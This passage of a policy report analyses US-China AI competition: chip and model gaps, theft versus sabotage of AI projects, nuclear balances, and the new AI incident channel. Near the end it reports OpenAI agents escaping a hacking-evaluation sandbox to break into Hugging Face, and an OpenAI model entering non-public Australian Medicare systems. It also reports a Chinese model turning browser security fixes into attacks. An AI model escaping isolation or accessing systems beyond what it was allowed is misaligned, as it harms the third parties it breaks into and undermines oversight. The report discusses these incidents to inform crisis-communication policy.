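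Estimates differ partly because they count different things. In its ownership figures, Epoch AI credits rented computing power to the cloud company, so chips that a Chinese developer rents from an American firm in Malaysia count as American. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.) The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China. If the American advantage is tenfold on that estimate, uncertainty about smuggling alone means it could be anywhere from sevenfold to twelvefold.

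The gap in production is wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their combined computing power would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at most. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimates 4 percent for 2026, even though it assumes Huawei makes two million chips. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processors with data. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Both estimates are based on the chips' specifications on paper and leave out China's other chip designers.

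National totals can mislead, because no single project uses all of a country's chips. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million. If Beijing pooled the whole country's chips, it could match OpenAI for a while, but every other AI user in China would have to go without. It would still have less than half of the 5 million that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* lists for Google. Pooling would also be hard to hide, and Washington would probably see it as the start of a sprint.

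### The lag between models

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at six and a half months. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

These figures cover different periods and models, and they also depend on when a follower counts as having caught up. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch's account of its method, counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the older one is significantly better. If Epoch compared the estimated scores directly, with no allowance for error, the lag would be six months instead of four.

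The estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 behind American models depends on how one treats measurement error. Kimi, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index of capabilities. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi was therefore eight months behind if one counts from GPT-5, but only five if one attributes its shortfall against Gemini to measurement error.

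Other measures express the gap as a percentage of benchmark scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, also from The Next Web, reports a different Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which the gap fell from 9 to 6 percent in one month. These percentages are hard to convert into time because all good models score near the maximum on an easy test, and a single new release can move the result.

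All of these estimates measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is different from when the follower will have what the leader has now. A frightened government needs to know when that will happen, which requires a forecast. The estimates also mostly compare released models, so a developer that keeps its best system to itself is further ahead than it looks.

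Computing power alone should produce a longer lag than the measured one. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of 13 months and attributes the difference to distillation. A simple formula helps to check this:

lag in years = ln R / ln g,

where R is the leader's advantage in computing power and g is the yearly growth in effective computing power, which includes better methods as well as more chips. A lag of 13 months with R at 16 implies that g is about 13. With the same g, an advantage of seven times would produce a lag of nine months, and an advantage of five times a lag of seven and a half. In the last case, China would be only a month closer than its chips would suggest, and there would be little left for copying to explain.

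The importance of distillation is therefore as uncertain as the compute ratio. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would leave more for copying to explain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a low-confidence guess that using a stronger model's outputs can shrink a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not close it.

### Money, power and weapons

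Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's account of the Stanford index. This 23-fold gap exaggerates the difference in resources, because private investment leaves out state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025.

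The shortage of money and chips affects China's goals in AI. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China, argues that Chinese policymakers and companies are competing in several AI races, with more emphasis on efficiency, adoption and robots than on AGI. A government doing well in some of these races has less reason to treat an American lead in the largest models as a defeat.

The military figures below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and some are estimates. The electricity figures are rounded national totals.

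| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2024 (terawatt-hours) | 4,400 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| Military spending, 2024 | $997 billion | $314 billion | $149 billion |
| Nuclear warheads in military stockpiles, January 2025 | 3,700 | 600 | 4,309 |
| Of which deployed | 1,770 | 24 | 1,718 |

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which partly compensates for its less efficient chips. American developers often have to wait for power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* describes how the US government has used emergency powers to speed up the supply of electricity to data centres. An attack on substations would probably delay an American developer longer than a Chinese one.

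Judging by warhead numbers, China seems to have more to fear from an American AI lead than Russia does. If AI-guided strikes and missile defences could one day stop 99 percent of a country's warheads, six of China's and 43 of Russia's would still get through. At 99.9 percent, China could expect fewer than one to get through, while Russia could still expect four. These estimates overstate how many would get through, since many of both countries' warheads are in storage. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. That alarms Washington, but it could also make Beijing less nervous about American progress in AI.

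Cyber forces are the hardest to compare. Christopher Wray, a former FBI director, said Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by 50 to one even if the whole staff worked only on China. This ratio compares China's hackers with the staff of a single US agency. In 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, placed the United States alone in the top tier for overall cyber power, with China and Russia in the second.

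Headcounts also matter less as AI takes over the work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. It also reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, including Russian intelligence.

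### Copying the leader or stopping it

A follower six months behind can close the gap by theft, which raises it to the leader's level, or by sabotage, which holds the leader back until the follower catches up. The table measures each country's level in months of progress beyond the follower's starting point. Both countries normally gain one month of progress per month. The thief can use the stolen model but learns nothing about how to build the next one. The saboteur ruins a training run that the leader needs six months to replace, but the leader keeps its chips and continues its other research.

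| Time since the act | Theft: leader | Theft: follower | Sabotage: leader | Sabotage: follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 months | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 months, just before the replacement run ends | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 months, just after it ends | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Theft closes the gap immediately, while sabotage closes it only at the end. Either way, the leader is six months ahead again after half a year. Neither changes how many chips each country has, so both countries return to the level their own resources allow. A thief that also learned the leader's methods would keep up for longer. But Epoch notes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that even a company that immediately understood a rival's innovations would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, while the rival moved further ahead.

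Destroying the leader's chips has a more lasting effect, though still a limited one. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If a country's total capacity grew at that rate and the country lost half its chips, ordinary deliveries would restore the old total in about five months. Capacity would be a quarter below the planned total after nine months and an eighth below after 18 months. The attacker could prevent this recovery by also stopping the supply of new chips. According to CNAS (2026), manufacturers already can't meet demand and need years to add capacity, so nobody could quickly make up for a lost factory.

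A state that can copy a rival's AI models has less reason to sabotage them, which is why Mueller thought that China might let the Americans go first. Delaney thinks that China may be confident it can follow quickly enough, especially if it can keep stealing poorly protected weights. The victim of sabotage would probably also improve its security before resuming work. If copying explains why China's lag is six and a half months rather than 13, China could expect its lag to double if it lost access to American models.

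Sabotage has one advantage over theft in that it slows the world's most advanced project. A government that feared an uncontrolled AI more than American dominance would have reason to prefer sabotage.

### Who has the most to lose

A shortage of chips can make stealing model weights more tempting, but it also makes the stolen weights less useful, because the thief can run fewer copies of the model. With seven times the computing power, the United States could run seven copies for every Chinese one. This advantage matters little if the thief wants one weapon design, but a great deal if the copies do AI research. Epoch expects that companies with more chips will increasingly use their best models to speed up their own work, which could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

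The leading country would lose more in an exchange of sabotage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. If each country destroyed one of these sites, the United States would lose 14 times as much capacity as China. As a share of national capacity, the American loss would be about twice China's if the United States has seven times as much capacity in total, but slightly smaller than China's if it has 16 times as much. The United States would also risk losing its lead.

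China would find its losses harder to replace than the United States would. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply. Washington still has good reason to keep sabotage of AI projects from becoming normal practice, even if its hackers are the best in the world.

Russia has the least to lose in AI and, in some respects, the most reason to take risks. No Russian company competes at the frontier, and stolen weights would be of limited use without the chips to run them at scale. The earlier calculation of acceptable risk counted war as a loss of 100 and losing parity as a loss of 50. If China sees an 80 percent chance of catching up in time, its expected loss from waiting is 10, and it should accept up to a 10 percent risk of war to remove the danger of losing parity. If Russia sees only a 10 percent chance, its expected loss is 45, and it should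 accept up to a 45 percent risk of war.

That calculation assumes that one attack removes the danger. A six-month delay achieves little for Russia unless Russia can repeat the attack or use the time to bargain. If the delay reduces its expected loss by a tenth, the acceptable risk of war falls to 4.5 percent. Russia's arsenal should also make it less afraid of domination than China is, and free Chinese models give it capable AI without any risk. Russia may be the state most willing to attack, as Delaney suggests, but its position is less desperate than its AI industry alone would imply.

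### Whether parity is safe

Some expect parity to be stable because neither side is about to dominate the other, while others think it would be dangerous because any small advance could decide the race. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a small lead grows or shrinks.

The record so far favours the first view. If having a lead made it easier to extend, the American lead should have grown steadily since 2023, but recent estimates are at or below the average for the whole period. Delaney adds that the size of the gap matters, and that there is no threshold at which reaching superintelligence a week early brings supremacy. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson argues that even a clear winner would gain the benefits gradually and would also bear the damage from accidents that AI causes, and that a country that came second but managed those risks better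 could overtake it.

The second view may become more accurate as AI systems do more of the research. So far people have directed most of it, and Epoch judges that the current gains from AI assistance are not yet "game-changing". A one-month lead that doubles every six months will reach 16 months after two years, while one that halves every six months will shrink to two days. After three months, though, the two leads would be about six weeks and three weeks. Epoch's estimate varies by two months depending on the method, much more than this three-week difference, so neither government could tell which kind of race it was in.

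Stuart Bremer's 1992 study of wars between 1816 and 1965 found that war was less likely when one country was overwhelmingly stronger than the other. But most of those wars came before nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other after their arsenals became roughly equal in the 1970s.

A wide lead gives a follower with enough chips more reason to steal. If the leader were two years ahead, sabotage that delayed it by six months would leave the follower 18 months behind, while a single theft could close the whole gap for a time. If good security prevented theft, sabotage would have to be repeated or far more destructive to make much difference, and the follower might instead give up and rely on its nuclear weapons.

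China is close behind the United States in models but far behind in chips. Its models stay close partly because it can rent American chips and learn from American models, and Washington is trying to restrict both. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said it may be "actually widening". A steady six-month lag gives Chinese leaders little reason to take risks. If they came to expect a two-year lag, they would face a version of the commitment problem, and sabotage would be most useful to them before the gap widened.

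## Official statements, agreements and crisis communication

Governments can make attacks on AI projects less likely by telling each other which acts they would punish, or by agreeing on limits. The American and Chinese governments have talked openly about spying and keeping humans in control of AI, but they have said almost nothing about what would happen if one of them wrecked the other's data centre.

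### What Trump's remark tolerates

"We spy on China, they spy on us," Donald Trump told Fox News in November 2026, shortly before his summit with Xi Jinping, according to Diario de Cuyo's *China habría hackeado varias agencias de Estados Unidos*, a Spanish version of the New York Times report. When news broke on 4 December that hackers linked to China had probably entered FBI and CIA systems, some outlets quoted the remark as if it were his response. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, for example, has him playing down the disruption and adding, "It's life." He was less relaxed about the FBI breach itself, which he called "not good", according to Webb (2026) in *Ai-powered Cyber Espionage In China*.

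The remark therefore doesn't show that Trump accepts those particular intrusions, but he had said much the same before. After a summit in Beijing in May, he told reporters that he had asked Xi about Chinese cyberattacks and that Xi had raised American ones in reply. "We spy like hell on them, too," Trump said, according to NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them* (2026). Asked whether he worried that China might be hiding code in American infrastructure, he said this was very possible and that the United States was "doing things to them" as well, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Gives Bonkers Approval to Massive Foreign Spying Ops* (2026). That answer goes beyond tolerating espionage, because code hidden in a power grid could later shut the grid down.

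His administration has been less forgiving. In the weeks before the May summit, it sanctioned Chinese firms that it accused of helping Iran target American positions, and prosecutors charged a California mayor with acting illegally as a Chinese agent, according to Latin Times' *Trump Acknowledges U.S. Cyber Operations Against China*. Yet the White House had reportedly told agencies to avoid unnecessary confrontations with Beijing. These few cases suggest, but do not establish, a rough practice of punishing individuals and companies while sparing the Chinese state, and another president could abandon it.

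China has not endorsed any such practice. Its embassy rejected the December accusations and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Beijing has also called the United States the world's biggest "hacking empire" and accused it of preparing for destructive attacks on Chinese infrastructure, according to Mint's *China's HARDCORE Response To Trump's 'Spy' Allegations On Beijing*. A government that denies spying can hardly say publicly which kinds of spying are acceptable. The two countries may still share a tacit limit, as Fischerkeller and his colleagues would expect, but their leaders' statements give little idea of where it lies, and neither leader mentioned model weights or training runs.

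### The missing red lines

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said publicly how it would respond to the theft of a frontier model or the sabotage of a data centre, though both can be blunt about other matters. In May, Xi warned Trump that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. Washington has hinted that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the loss of a data centre would qualify.

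The United States and China may be silent deliberately, or they may be undecided. Either way, their silence is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), because Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted rivals to discuss red lines in advance. There is no public sign that the two governments have done so in the 21 months since the proposal was published.

Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he enforced this, Washington would have to decide slightly less often whether an attack on a site in the Gulf was an attack on the United States.

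Chinese scholars who write about AI and security for foreign readers worry mainly about accidents. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), by the center's deputy director, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. That aim concerns fighting faster once a war has begun, and is little evidence of whether China would start a war to stop a rival's AI project.

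No prominent Chinese official or scholar seems to have publicly called for such an attack. This is only slightly reassuring, because if Chinese leaders were discussing one, outsiders would probably not know. The details of Kennedy's deliberations about bombing China's nuclear programme came out only when the documents were declassified.

### What the two governments have agreed

The most specific agreement dates from late 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that AI should never decide to launch a nuclear war. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between the think tank and Tsinghua University.

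Official talks had gone less well. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. This mismatch may partly explain the results. More than two years passed without another official round, which Xiao finds remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

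Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their governments have described the results differently:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the name agreed by both leaders | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Prompt warning of serious incidents involving either side's "super intelligence" models | A channel for AI-related incidents |
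| Military use, November 2026 | No major military operation without human involvement | AI must always remain under human control |
| Further limits, November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", without details | More cooperation on AI risks |

The argument over the name could matter if the name decides which incidents the channel covers. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump said Xi seemed to like "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording. Artex, the automated hacking tool, is not a superintelligence by any definition, so a government that didn't want to discuss an attack that used it could argue that the channel was meant for something else.

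The United States and China seem to want different things from their AI talks. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, while a Chinese spokesman emphasised a central role for the United Nations. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November he also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

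The next round was due in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of a separate working session or of any testing methods exchanged. The clearest result was reported by Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

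Even as Bessent described it, the agreement is open to broad interpretation. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as ruling out autonomy in "major" operations, which might leave smaller ones to machines. A person who approved a computer's list of targets in a few seconds would arguably be involved. An intelligence agency that sabotaged a training run might not consider the sabotage a military operation.

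Trump's change of attitude may matter more than the text. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but on 20 November he announced them. His Commerce Department tightened the chip rules that same week. The two governments seem willing to talk about shared dangers without slowing the competition, and Bessent said the competition would not affect the military understanding.

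### What a channel can settle

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slow their communications were. According to Lawfare, the Soviet ambassador in Washington had relied on a messenger to take his telegrams to Western Union, and worried that the messenger might stop to chat with a girl. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the agreement to an American working paper of December 1962 about the danger of war through accident, miscalculation or failed communication.

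A crisis channel lets governments communicate faster, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose a government finds an intruder in the networks of its AI laboratories and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival ordered a deliberate attack. The rival calls to say that it didn't. A guilty government would make the same call, so the estimate should stay at 40 percent.

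Evidence is more useful. Suppose an innocent government could produce convincing computer logs 80 percent of the time, and a guilty one could fake them 10 percent of the time. If the logs arrive, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 8 percent.

If the logs don't arrive, the recipient's suspicion rises from 40 to 75 percent. An innocent government that can't yet explain what happened may therefore look guiltier than if nobody had expected an explanation. If the recipient understood that only one innocent government in five could find the logs in time, its suspicion would rise only to 43 percent. The two sides would do well to agree in advance on what a first message should contain and how long the evidence might take to gather.

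The United States and China do not seem to have agreed on a threshold for using their direct channel for AI incidents. Their public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The closest thing to a threshold is in Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), which reports that earlier talks concerned incidents serious enough to affect national security. Each government would presumably judge that for itself. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who lack agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds will get "a channel rather than a process".

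States that have a crisis channel may not use it. India and Pakistan, for example, have crisis links that they don't use. China or the United States could decide that reporting an accident at one of its AI laboratories would reveal too much about its progress.

### When a company's own agents break in

During the Cuban missile crisis, each government mostly knew what its own forces were doing. With AI, a government may not know that one of its companies has attacked someone. Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show how this can happen.

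In July Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for other developers, discovered that someone had broken into its systems. It didn't know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had done it, according to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of its likely cause to 20 July. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. METR later found that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

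For a week, the company apparently did not know it was responsible. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had called Washington on 14 July, American officials could have sincerely denied any involvement and been wrong. This is speculation, but the timing makes it plausible. Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, which looks more like a state campaign than an accident. The correction a week later would have sounded like a cover story, and Beijing might have trusted the next denial less.

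Americans might have judged a Chinese model just as harshly. Stella Biderman, head of the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the break-in an act of cyberwarfare.

In the other incident, in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes reported this on 17 November, so the public may not have known for as long as five months, though Australian officials may have known sooner.

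Australia is an American ally and had good reason to accept OpenAI's explanation. China would have had less reason to accept it if the same model had entered one of its ministries, particularly as OpenAI also works for the American military. Chinese investigators would have correctly identified the model as American but misjudged the purpose of the intrusion. A longer delay would have made this mistake harder to correct, because the two governments might already have retaliated.

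Once people know that AI agents sometimes escape from tests, a government that sabotaged a rival's training run could blame a runaway agent. The victim might then hesitate to retaliate. Mueller already considered attribution the weak point of deterrence by punishment, and genuine accidents make attribution harder.

The incident channel could help with accidents like these, provided the developer noticed what its agents had done and promptly told its government. Washington and Beijing could make this more likely by requiring their companies to report such escapes within hours and to keep logs that an outsider could check. Without these requirements, the longest delay would be inside the company, and a faster line between the two capitals would not shorten it.

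### Why promises are harder to check than accidents

An incident leaves traces that two governments can examine together, whereas checking a promise not to build something dangerous means looking for activity that the other side may be hiding.

In their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear technology has visible facilities and relatively few uses, so inspectors can learn a lot about it without seeing much else. But military and civilian AI are often the same system doing the same kind of work. To learn what a model is for, inspectors would have to look closely at military operations and commercial secrets, which neither government wants to show them.

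To verify the 2024 nuclear understanding, American inspectors would have to examine the software that controls Chinese missiles and confirm that no AI could launch them. They might then learn how to disable that software, which is the kind of secret access that Gartzke and Lindsay consider dangerous in a crisis. The agreement probably needs little checking in calm conditions, since neither leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. But if one side began to fear for its command system, it could be tempted to break the agreement. In Schneider and colleagues' war game, several teams in that position planned to automate retaliation.

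Inspecting an AI laboratory would also risk exposing sensitive information beyond what the inspectors came to check. Chinese inspectors who wanted proof that an American company was not automating its research would need to see how it did that research, which could help China catch up. American inspectors in China might find out where smuggled chips had gone. Inspections that reveal more about the danger are likely to reveal more of this other information too.

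Vaynman and Volpe propose making military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones, so that inspectors would not need to search every system. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce shared standards, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products and the cartel could shut non-members out of valuable markets.

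This could make limits on AI weapons more practical. It would do less about a race to superintelligence, in which the feared system might begin as an ordinary commercial model and have no military label until its owner decided to use it as a weapon. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation could start with sharing limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details. The two governments could probably manage that, but neither would learn from such exchanges whether the other had secretly started to automate its AI research.
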